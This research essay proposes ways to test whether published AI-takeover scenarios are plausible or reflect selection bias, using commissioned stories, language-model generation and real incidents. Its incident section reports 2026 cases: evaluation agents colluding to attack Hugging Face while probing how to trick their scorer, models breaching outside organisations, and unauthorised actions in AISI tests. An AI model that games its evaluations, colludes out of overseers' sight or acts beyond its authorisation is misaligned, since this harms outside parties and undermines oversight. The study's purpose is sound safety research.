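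Skilled writers can make weak premises read well, and some do so knowingly. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, ran a contest for hopeful stories about AI. In *Imagine a World*, its podcast about the contest, one entrant calls it "extremely contrived" for AI to develop as fast as it does in their own story and still be handled well enough to give people a real chance of survival. Random assignment spreads skilled writers over both groups, and the editor's plain style removes some of their advantage.

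Organisers should also include a few decoys, which are stories by good writers with a deliberate contradiction in the plot. If judges rate the decoys as highly as the other stories, they can't tell a sound story from a well-written one, and equal ratings for dense and sparse cells would not be evidence that the two are equally plausible.

### New scenarios from changed assumptions

Nobody appears to have run this protocol on AI takeover, but several projects have used parts of it. In their companion piece, which comes closest, Clarke and Martin compared the seven scenarios on four further characteristics: the human decisions a takeover depends on, the competitive pressure to deploy AI, the abilities the systems need, and how far developers can correct misbehaviour with short-term fixes. They then changed some of these to produce four new scenarios.

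| New scenario | What happens | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by narrow AI | One system uses a single strong advantage to subvert the rest of the world. | Incremental, one system, low generality: previously empty |
| Compounding Disasters | Misleading AI advisers and rogue weapons cause a series of disasters, which leave society too weak to resist a takeover. | Incremental, several systems, outer: already the densest cell |
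| Automated War | Military systems that pursue their operators' goals misjudge one another and fight wars that nobody can call off. | Incremental, several systems, neither outer nor inner |
| Failed Production Web | Business systems defraud and then physically attack one another, killing humans as a side effect. | Incremental, several systems, possibly inner: already occupied |

Clarke and Martin were not trying to fill sparse cells, and none of their four stories involves sudden progress. Only the narrow AI story clearly falls in an empty part of the 32-cell space. They report no blind ratings, so the plausibility of that story relative to the familiar ones is unknown.

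### Vignettes and writing workshops

AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) collected short, concrete histories of how AI might develop, partly to fill out the space of plausible scenarios and so reduce bias in thinking about the future. But participants chose what to write with "no particular systematic method", so the project did not target sparse cells. Participants asked others to criticise the realism of their drafts and revised until the objections subsided. Our protocol allows only one round of revision, because unlimited revision would leave the scenarios in some cells more polished than those in others.

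The project's stories went into the group's wider collection of AI fiction, where entries can have labels such as "fast takeoff" and "government project". Researchers could use these labels to look for missing combinations, although many entries are incomplete. The collection's recommendation rating can't replace a separate plausibility rating, because it combines realism with readability and the ability to evoke a useful intuition, and AI Impacts calls it very rough.

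*Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (Kokotajlo, 2021) announced a two-day online event where people would write future histories and criticize the implausible parts of one another's. One sample objection was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" For people unsure how to start, Kokotajlo linked to a random future generator, which is similar to drawing cells at random, but using it was optional.

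A reader named Donald Hobson replied with a sketch in which narrow AI learns to generate persuasive ideologies on demand, ideologues crowd out researchers, and society struggles to make advanced chips. The method is then lost because its inventors hadn't shared it widely, and society slowly recovers. Hobson wasn't trying to write a takeover, but his sketch suggests that a system could wreck the society that keeps it running before it gains control, an obstacle a commissioned writer might record for this cell.

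The best-known story from the workshop is *What 2026 looks like*. Kokotajlo wrote it one year at a time, each following from the last. He stopped at 2026, before any takeover, so the story belongs to no cell. He admitted that at numerous points a step seemed implausible to him, but he couldn't think of a better one and moved on. A failure log would list those points so other writers could try to fix them.

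At a later workshop, participants wrote five-stage scenarios leading to superintelligence and reviewed them in groups of three. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* reports that nearly all of the 23 people who gave feedback thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and that they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Six people agreed to share their scenarios. Participants wrote their own forecasts, so again nobody was assigned a sparse cell.

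The reviewers' method is still useful for judging commissioned stories. They considered how their forecasts, including their probability that humans would be disempowered, would change if they saw a colleague's scenario come true up to a given stage. In a takeover study, the stage at which judges' estimates stop rising would help locate the weak step. However, the organisers of a slightly modified version for a student group dropped these estimates and thought this was an improvement, so judges may find the estimates tedious to make.

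Outside reviewers can also add missing branches. The Centre for Future Generations first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. After experts suggested that rival countries might act more cautiously and settle into a lasting standoff, the team wrote both endings.

### Contests and role-play

Prize contests attract many more writers. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* drew entries from 144 teams in 44 countries and selected 20 finalists. Its rules set the stories in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and excluded dystopias, major wars and global catastrophes, so no entry could fill a takeover cell, dense or sparse. However, its requirement that teams give at least two events and one figure for each year of their timeline would suit a commissioning study, because it makes the amount of detail easier to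 equalise.

The institute also ran *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), a contest for educational material on the risks of superintelligence. It offered a top prize of $20,000 and five of $10,000, and nine judges chose the winners from more than 180 submissions. A brief about superintelligence steers entrants towards the best-known stories, and an educational prize rewards clear explanation as well as plausibility. The Open Philanthropy (2023) contest on AI worldviews offered $225,000 for new considerations about AI timelines and risk, but it asked for essays, not scenarios. The total prize money shows that funders have paid for exercises on this scale.

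Organisers can steer writers away from familiar plots by banning those plots. Levent's *Stories for the Future* describes a Stanford workshop that paired AI researchers with screenwriters and banned scenes about AI as a threat or about whether AI is a person. That ban ruled out every takeover scenario, but a takeover study could ban only the combinations that already have many scenarios.

In a role-play exercise, people act as company leaders, governments or AI systems, and their moves determine the story. No single author controls the ending, which avoids the problem of writing backwards from it. Kokotajlo's team drew on wargames of this kind for *AI 2027*, along with trend extrapolation and expert feedback. The team used them to develop one detailed scenario it thought likely, not to search for neglected takeovers.

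Organisers could start a game inside a sparse cell. For the empty cell, the game would begin just after a sudden jump in AI abilities, with several players each controlling an AI system that has a different secret goal. Repeating the game with new players would show how often the systems take over together, how often one defeats the others, and how often humans regain control. These frequencies would depend heavily on the rules about what each system can do, so organisers should also vary those rules.

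### Collaborations between people who disagree

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. People who attribute the clustering to plausibility and people who attribute it to selection bias could use this method to choose the combinations and judges, and to decide which predictions to register.

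The best-known example on AI risk suggests that such work may do little to change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* summarises a project in April and May 2023 with 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses over the next century. It followed a 2022 tournament that had found large disagreements between the two groups. According to the journalist Dylan Matthews, extensive exposure to new information and opposing arguments did not change participants' beliefs dramatically. The project was about the overall level of risk, so it did not produce scenarios for sparse cells or compare different kinds of takeover.

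Judges with such fixed views will probably apply them to every story. A sceptic may rate every takeover 1 and a worried specialist may rate every one 8, whichever cells the stories come from. Each judge should therefore read stories from both groups, and analysts should compare each judge's ratings of the two groups. Otherwise, a group that happened to have more sceptical judges would look less plausible.

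Writers should choose their own end dates. If every commissioned story had to end by 2050, judges might mark down gradual takeovers only because they seemed rushed. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Judges should rate how plausible each story is as a way for a takeover to happen, regardless of the date.

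## Generating scenarios with language models

Drafting 128 commissioned stories would take human writers more than 1,000 hours. A language model could draft them in an afternoon, and researchers could ask it for stories in every cell. But language models are trained on text that probably includes the published takeover scenarios, so their stories count as evidence only if the test keeps the models from repeating those scenarios.

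### Why free generation is a weak test

Free generation, in which researchers ask a model for any takeover story, does nothing to prevent this repetition, so its result has a likelihood ratio of 1, as in the earlier example.

The model may also exaggerate the gap between dense and sparse cells. Suppose the training text contains 12 stories from a dense cell for each one from a sparse cell. If later training squares those odds, the model will write 144 dense-cell stories for each sparse-cell story. The higher ratio contains no new information about AI takeover, even though it looks like stronger evidence.

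### How similar models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They put 100 such requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

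In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different requests. Different models' answers to the same request were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this reference point makes the similarity look more striking than it is, because two answers to the same request share a subject, a language and usually a format even when their ideas differ. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they measured the similarity between pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one calling time a river and the other a thief. The median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of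 the pairs exceeded 0.8.

Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs of responses to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so some of the sameness is real, but less than the original comparison suggested.

The two teams also disagree about metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues described two visible groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had a language model label the images in each. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In the original models' answers, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant image and many rare ones, and a free-generation test of takeover stories would probably produce the same pattern.

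People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that repeat the comparison may have narrowed human expression or copied it faithfully. Only human answers to the same request could show which. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Anyone who commissions takeover stories from people could receive model-written ones too, and may need to supervise the writing.

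*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking models for single words. It gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

The census also compared the models' answers with those people gave in a study of word associations, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. For trees, "oak" made up 95% and 31%. The comparison is rough because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who each listed several examples, and Parikh used only the first.

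In the 14 categories with full human data, 92% of the models' usual answers were ones that some person had also given. The models mostly chose among human answers but gave the most common one much more often than people did. If they choose plots the same way, a takeover story that makes up a third of the published literature could make up nearly all of a model's output. None of these three studies asked for takeover stories, and choosing a one-word answer is much simpler than choosing a plot, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

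### Measuring variety by wording and by assumptions

Average embedding similarity is easy to calculate for thousands of stories but is a poor measure of whether they share assumptions. Stories about one AI seizing a bank and one AI seizing a navy use different words but may fall in the same cell. Changing "one system" to "five systems" in the bank story would move it to another cell but hardly change its embedding.

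The alternative is to code each story by its variables and count the cells. The number of filled cells can mislead, since a cell with one story counts as much as a cell with 70. The effective number of cells corrects for this. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, use the same measure, which comes from ecology, to count distinct AI models:

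*D* = exp(−Σ *w* ln *w*)

Here *w* is the share of stories in each filled cell. Suppose a model writes 100 stories, with 70 in one cell, 10 in each of two others and 5 in each of two more. Five cells are filled, but *D* is about 2.7, so the collection is as varied as one spread evenly over fewer than three cells.

Wording can become more varied while ideas barely change. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five ways of asking for more original metaphors on 12 topics. The most effective prompt told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. This nearly tripled one measure of embedding spread, from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the share that could not be classified roughly doubled.

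Coders also need a rule for answers that contain several ideas. Of the 750 metaphor answers, 132 listed several metaphors instead of giving one. Excluding those lists reduced the effective number of images from 6.2 to 1.9. A model asked for a takeover story may likewise list four possible plots and develop none. Researchers should ask for one complete story and exclude lists, or they may mistake a list of undeveloped plots for a wide range of scenarios.

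Even a careful count of cells misses assumptions that nobody thought to code. For example, every story might assume that governments notice nothing until the end. A coder can catch some of these assumptions by taking a sample of stories and listing what must be true for each plot to work.

### Directed generation for every cell

In directed generation, researchers assign the cell, so the model's preference for familiar plots matters less.

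Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used a similar method to generate requests that force an AI assistant to choose between two values, such as business success and strict adherence to a task. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write a request for each pair, along with versions that leaned towards one value or the other. They used three models because each tended to write about different topics. After they removed refusals and unfinished attempts, more than 410,000 requests remained.

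Refusals matter especially for takeover stories because a model may decline to write about an engineered pathogen but readily write about a slow loss of influence. If researchers discard refusals, the cells that need dangerous plots will seem harder to fill for reasons unrelated to plausibility. They should report refusals for each cell, separately from stories that fail.

A model can also start the assigned story and then drift back to a familiar plot. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse. When the prompt left the nurse's gender open, the model usually made the nurse a woman. Even when the opening words referred to the nurse and "his partner", it sometimes twisted the story to make the nurse a woman. A model told to write about several AI systems might similarly soon have one absorb the others.

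Coders who don't know which cell each story was assigned to can measure this drift. Suppose 57 of 60 stories written for a dense cell stay in it, but only 36 of 60 stay in a sparse one. The other 24 may have drifted because the sparse combination is strained or because the model tends to write certain kinds of stories. Researchers can tell the model which variable changed in each of the 24 and ask for one revision. If most of the revised stories work without extra assumptions, the model's tendency is the better explanation, but if each needs an unlikely coincidence, the combination is probably strained.

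Asking one model for many stories per cell adds little, because the stories will resemble one another. If their plausibility ratings have a correlation of 0.3, 20 stories give about as much information as three independent ones, and five give about as much as 2.3. Five stories per cell from each of three model families would make 120 across the eight cells, which a judge could read in about 12 hours at six minutes a story. The judges should rate them blind, under the same rules as the commissioned human stories.

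Language models make poor substitutes for those judges. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from language models. The scores matched notably less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them, and both are likely with takeover stories. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models prefer text resembling their own. Zhang and colleagues had three leading models judge whether answers complied with a company's written rules, and each pair of models agreed only about 70% of the time. Models could still do a first round of coding if people check a sample.

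### Neutral prompts, model families and training stages

A neutral prompt leaves out takeover, misalignment and the famous stories, and asks about one mechanism. To test whether sudden progress could still leave several competing AI systems, researchers could ask: "A company finds a way to train AI at a hundredth of the usual cost. How long will it take five competitors to do the same?" The answer may draw on training data about patents, staff turnover and industrial espionage. Researchers can ask the same question about batteries or a drug. If the model predicts that rivals will catch up within months for every product except AI, either AI differs from the other products or the takeover stories have influenced the answer. The model's explanation may show which.

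Asking for an unusual takeover is less useful, because it could move the models from one well-known story to the next. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits instead of the four they gave for "a fruit", but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. Models that avoid the most common answer also tend to share a second choice. Among those that didn't name ketchup as a condiment, 91% of answers were mustard.

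Changing the randomness setting is not a reliable remedy either. In the census, 47 of the 105 models gave answers that were just as varied when Parikh asked for no randomness. With reasoning switched on, 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers. Researchers should record both settings and use the same ones for dense and sparse cells.

Using several model families guards against the quirks of one developer's models. Parikh found that related models share rare answers more often than expected by chance. But models from different companies also agree on the most common answers, so the same takeover story from three families does not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

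Researchers can also compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with later versions trained to answer requests. Parikh did this with the open model OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model gave the other models' favourite answer 23% of the time. The share rose to 54% after fine-tuning on example answers and was 57% after two further stages of training. Part of the jump came from learning to answer questions at all. The base models also tended to favour the same answers before fine-tuning. They ranked the favourite first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

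If a base model generates scenarios in a sparse takeover cell more often than its tuned version does, fine-tuning has suppressed those scenarios. This is evidence of selection by the model's developers, but only weak evidence about why human writers neglected the cell. The base model learned from the same published stories, so writers could have neglected the cell either because its scenarios are implausible or because of selection bias.

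A model trained without any takeover stories would be far more informative. If its stories clustered in the same cells, copying could not be the reason. But filtering the stories out of a large model's training data would also mean removing reviews, summaries and forum discussions of them, and training the model would be expensive. Testing older models is a cheaper but weaker option, which works because a model trained before a story appeared cannot have copied it.

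### Asking for the contradiction, then for the answer

Models can also do what the human judges of assumption pairs did earlier. One model objects to a cell, a model from another family answers, and a specialist decides whether the answer works. For the cell that combines sudden progress with several inner-misaligned systems, one model might object that the first system to improve would disable its rivals. The other might answer that several laboratories adopt the same published method within days, which a commissioned writer could use as a plot step.

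A model asked for a contradiction will nearly always supply one, so the test must include dense cells too. Suppose specialists find that 2 of 10 objections to the dense cells remain unanswered, against 7 of 10 for the sparse cell. If each objection has a 0.2 probability of remaining unanswered when a cell is plausible and 0.6 when it is implausible, the sparse cell's result favours implausibility by about 273 to 1, assuming the ten objections are independent. If all seven unanswered objections are versions of "the first system disables its rivals", they amount to one objection, and the ratio is only 3 to 1.

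### Simulated experts

Some researchers use language models inside the structured methods that screen scenarios for consistency. To study Germany's energy transition, Ross and Ross had one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts who agreed on 15 variables with three states each. Scoring the cross-impacts between these states takes 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 judgments. Ross and Ross instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to converge too quickly, but also to settle on one answer for each item.

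Ross and Ross kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so anyone can trace a score to the argument behind it. Human panels rarely leave such a record. However, neither the transcripts nor the random-error trials described earlier can show whether a score is right.

The same model also plays all five experts, so they share its training. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the five would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent experts. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts, which would help to the extent that the models differ.

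The later stages of the study also selected among futures. The process narrowed 10,000 simulated runs to four candidate pathways, and ten simulated stakeholders chose one. Their instructions favoured pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, so a high-emissions future needed special justification. This suits a study of climate policy, but it makes the final choice partly a matter of preference.

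A takeover study could first test its simulated panel against human experts. The climate researchers who screened the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways collected 1,404 scores from 19 specialists. A simulated panel could score the same pairs, and researchers could compare the two sets of scores and the futures each set supports. The published results may be in the model's training data, so unpublished scores from a new human panel would make a better test.

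Models could also judge whether pairs of assumptions contradict each other, and a small set of far-future scenarios would be a convenient test. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) uses morphological analysis to develop ten scenarios for Earth in 1,000 years. Its matrix of global factors has two kinds of economy, four of political rule and two of society, which gives 16 combinations and only 20 pairs of assumptions to check. Researchers could have several people and several models judge all 20 pairs separately in under an hour, then compare the answers.

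The instructions would need more care than usual because Haqq-Misra and colleagues first describe inconsistent scenarios as logically impossible or paradoxical, but later say that their screening also removes unlikely ones. A model that followed the second description would delete improbable cells as if they were contradictory. Haqq-Misra and colleagues do not treat their ten scenarios as forecasts or assign them probabilities, so a model's agreement with their screening would show that it can apply the method, but not whether it can judge likelihood.

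### When model-written stories join the literature

Rios-Sialer argues that homogenization, the loss of variety in what models write, should be a central concern of AI safety. One reason is that rare cases can matter most. Planners need to prepare for unlikely catastrophes, which a model that returns only typical outputs leaves out. Rios-Sialer supports this mainly by argument, with the nurse stories as an illustration. Jiang and colleagues also describe homogeneity as a long-term safety risk, but Schaeffer and colleagues consider the evidence for a dangerous effect inconclusive.

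If several government departments ask chatbots for takeover scenarios, they may receive the same story and take the agreement as a sign that the story is likely. Some of those stories will be published, and later models will train on them.

Hodel and West studied this kind of loop by training small language models on their own output for ten rounds. They split a fixed amount of training data among one, two, four or 16 models. A single model predicted the original human text best in the first few rounds, but the group of four did best on average over all ten. The models were far too small to write a takeover story, and the experiment measured how well they predicted text, not the range of their ideas. The result is still another reason for coders to record which scenarios a model drafted.

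### Which model results would change the odds

The probabilities in this table are guesses, intended to show how differently the results should count. Ratios above 1 favour selection.

| Result for a sparse cell | Probability under selection | Probability under plausibility | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation misses the cell. | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Models asked for an unusual takeover agree on another familiar plot. | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
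| A base model reaches the cell more often than its tuned version. | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| A simulated panel finds the cell inconsistent. | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Answers to neutral prompts support the cell's combination of assumptions. | 0.6 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| Human judges rate directed stories as high as those for dense cells. | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Neither the models nor outside specialists can answer an objection to the cell. | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

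The first three results have a ratio of 1 because they reflect the models' habits. The simulated panel's result is weak evidence because its experts may be repeating the published stories. High ratings for directed stories are stronger evidence, since the model had to depart from its usual patterns and people judged the result. Low ratings would have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, a ratio of about 0.6, because a model may write a poor story for a plausible cell.

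The unanswered objection is the strongest result in the table because the specialists also failed to answer it. If the models alone had failed, it might have been because they lacked an idea that no published story contains.

Starting from even odds, supportive answers to neutral prompts and high ratings for directed stories would together raise the odds that selection emptied the cell to about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. This assumes the two results are independent, which is generous if the same models produced both. Because 77% is below the 80% threshold used earlier, the cell would remain undetermined until human writers or independent experts added evidence.

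## Checking scenarios against real incidents and past predictions

Survey respondents, commissioned writers and language models may all have learned what a takeover looks like from the same published stories. Real incidents are a useful check because writers' sense of what is plausible or dramatic doesn't affect what happens, such as how many AI systems break into computers without permission and why they do it.

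### Turning incidents into data

Researchers would list incidents in which AI systems acted beyond their authorisation and code each one with the variables they used for the corpus. They would then count the stories that have the same combination of values, including only those published before the incident because later writers may have borrowed from it. Coders should classify each incident before they look for matching stories, because a famous plot could otherwise influence their choices.

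Public incident lists help researchers find cases but are a poor basis for coding them. The OECD's online monitor, for example, has AI-generated summaries. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) combines attacks on three organisations and dates them between April and July 2026. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. Coders should therefore work from the reports of developers and investigators, and decide beforehand what counts as one incident, so that an attack by 700 AI agents is counted once.

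METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has proposed questions for investigators that would also suit a coding sheet. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they include which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse under other circumstances.

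### Three cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

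Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, not to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions and 21 in helping other agents. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol did this classification, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. Other copies of the model had taken part in the attack.

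After OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its own Claude models and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that six had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. When there were signs that the targets were real, the oldest of the three models involved continued its attack, the second concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped.

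The third case comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the institute saw signs of possible deception and had not anticipated such severe behaviour.

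The table codes the three cases, with question marks beside uncertain codes.

| Variable | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Several (?) | One in each run | One in each run (?) |
| Coordination | Extensive, with some conflict | None reported | Some (?) |
| Motive | Learning how the scorer worked (?) | Completing the assigned task | Completing the assigned task (?) |
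| Speed | Three days from the first message to the break-in | Within single runs | Within single runs |
| Detection | Hugging Face cut off access two days after the break-in; OpenAI's alert came six days later | Anthropic's later reviews, after up to seven months | AISI noticed unusual data transfers |
| Misalignment | Outer, inner or both (?) | Neither (?) | Undetermined (?) |

### How uncertain codes change the match

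The number of systems in the Hugging Face attack is hard to code because about 95% of the attackers were copies of one model. A coder could count them as one system, since copies may share tendencies. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack, and some gave up their chance of passing the test to help the others. But the agents also had different tasks and got in one another's way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause.

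OpenAI's findings also support two answers on misalignment, outer and inner. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed their test environments for ways to cheat, and the training reinforced this behaviour. That suggests outer misalignment, because the training rewarded something its designers didn't want. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when agents that had learned to cooperate in some tasks also cooperated in tasks where they should have worked alone, which is closer to inner misalignment.

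These two choices determine how well earlier stories match the incident. The eight entries from the comparison of seven scenarios all predate it. If *Soft takeoff* counts as outer misalignment, they divide as follows:

| | Outer misalignment | Inner misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Several systems | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| One system | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The incident therefore resembles half of the entries or only one, depending on the coder. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her surprise could mean that the published stories had left out something important, but it could also have been about the timing or size of the attack.

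Anthropic's cases match none of the eight entries if coders accept the company's account. Anthropic found no evidence that a model pursued a goal of its own, and attributes the incidents mainly to a mistaken test setup. The closest published story is Clarke and Martin's *Automated War*, in which military systems misjudge one another. The incidents show that an AI system can cause harm by doing its assigned task under a false belief. The seven original stories leave out this possibility, which is modest evidence that writers neglected it. However, Anthropic has an interest in describing its models as obedient. A coder could also reasonably classify the oldest model as outer-misaligned, because it continued after recognising that its target was real.

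The corpus's speed variable can't be coded from an incident, because it describes the pace of AI progress and the table gives only the pace of a single event. Incidents can therefore help to compare one system with several, but they can't show whether several inner-misaligned systems are more likely to take over after sudden or incremental progress. They also can't test the gap at narrow AI, because all three cases come from tests of general models.

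Detection times depend on when coders think an incident began. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, 68 days before OpenAI's alert on 19 July. OpenAI unintentionally erased that message board while repairing its systems, and on 8 July, 11 days before the alert, agents built the one they used for the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings. One OpenAI team noticed the messages in late May, but the people who handled the July problems didn't know what the messages meant. Coders should record separately when anyone first saw the behaviour and when the people in charge understood it.

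### What small failures can't show

None of these incidents came close to a takeover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found that they only rarely tried to deceive people. The attack faded after many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators don't know, so it provides little evidence about how such agents would respond if people tried to stop them. The scope OpenAI had agreed with the investigators did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is the question that matters most for takeover.

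The most common kind of small failure may not be the kind that leads to most takeovers. Suppose 90 of 100 incidents involve several systems and 10 involve one, but a failure with one system is 20 times as likely to grow into a takeover. Failures with one system would then cause about 69% of takeovers (200 ÷ 290). The ratio of 20 is invented, and no incident so far is enough to estimate it.

Reporting is selective too. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the January incident was found only in August, during a much larger search. A company that never searches will have no such incidents to report. Even thorough reports have limits. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and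 could remove non-public information from their text, though they say the removals didn't affect their conclusions except where noted.

Test conditions also affect how often incidents occur. About 1 in 12 of the AISI runs included unauthorised actions, compared with about 1 in 23,500 of the runs in Anthropic's first review. AISI gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic had tried to withhold it. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each appear in two of the three cases, and all three cases come from cybersecurity tests with weakened safeguards, so they provide much less evidence than three unrelated incidents would.

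Published stories may influence the incidents themselves. The agents' training data probably included fiction and forum posts about AI systems that conspire, and some of the agents at OpenAI called themselves a "swarm" or "collective". If the agents learned such behaviour from stories, an incident that resembles a familiar plot is weaker evidence that the plot was plausible when someone wrote it. It is harder to attribute an incident to the influence of stories if it resembles no published story.

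### Stories with dates

Some scenarios make predictions that people can check before any takeover happens. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* is a good one to check because he published it in 2021 and nearly all of the period it covers has now passed. It describes a single timeline, covering growth in computing power, new algorithms and the incentives of institutions. The timeline stops before any takeover, so a perfect record would support its assumptions about the pace of progress but wouldn't show whether one system or several would take over, or what their goals would be.

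Kokotajlo's organisation has graded *AI 2027*, its later scenario, against events. Writers who grade their own scenario decide which sentences count as predictions and how generously to treat near misses, so outsiders should repeat the grading. They could list the predictions before the outcomes are known, and score the order of events separately from the dates, since a scenario can predict the right developments but be wrong about how soon they arrive.

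Graders also need to know how hard the predictions were. If seven of a story's ten predictions come true, but extending existing trends would have got six right, the story has added little. Sarma and colleagues point out that scores on leading benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, often get so close to the maximum within two years of the benchmark's release that they can't show further progress. Predictions about benchmark scores can therefore become useless before the predicted date arrives.

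The Centre for Future Generations set thresholds that outsiders can check, such as whether anyone has released the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. But its team updated the scenarios until April 2025, so only later events can test them.

Sarma and colleagues raise the further problem that forecasts can shape what they predict. For example, a government that reads a convincing story about an AI race may start racing. The story would then look accurate partly because people believed it.

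When a scenario matches events, the match is counted as support only for that type of scenario. A story about one superintelligence and a story about several might describe 2025 and 2026 identically. If only the first has been written, only the first can be scored as accurate, even though the events fit both equally well. The climate scenarios had the same problem when measured emissions turned out high.

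Dense cells also have more chances to produce a success. Suppose every story, in any cell, has a 10% chance of tracking events well. A cell with 20 stories then has an 88% chance of containing at least one success, while a cell with one story has a 10% chance. People will remember the successful story and may conclude that its cell was the most plausible. Comparing the share of successful stories in each cell would avoid this mistake, but it requires some stories in the sparse cells.

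Researchers could ask the writers of commissioned stories to include dated predictions, then grade the stories for dense and sparse cells together. Only predictions on which the cells differ can help to choose between them. For example, a writer whose story combines sudden progress with several systems might predict that rival laboratories will match a breakthrough within months, while a writer with a one-system story predicts a much longer delay. If both stories also predict more spending on computer chips, they will get the same grade on that prediction.
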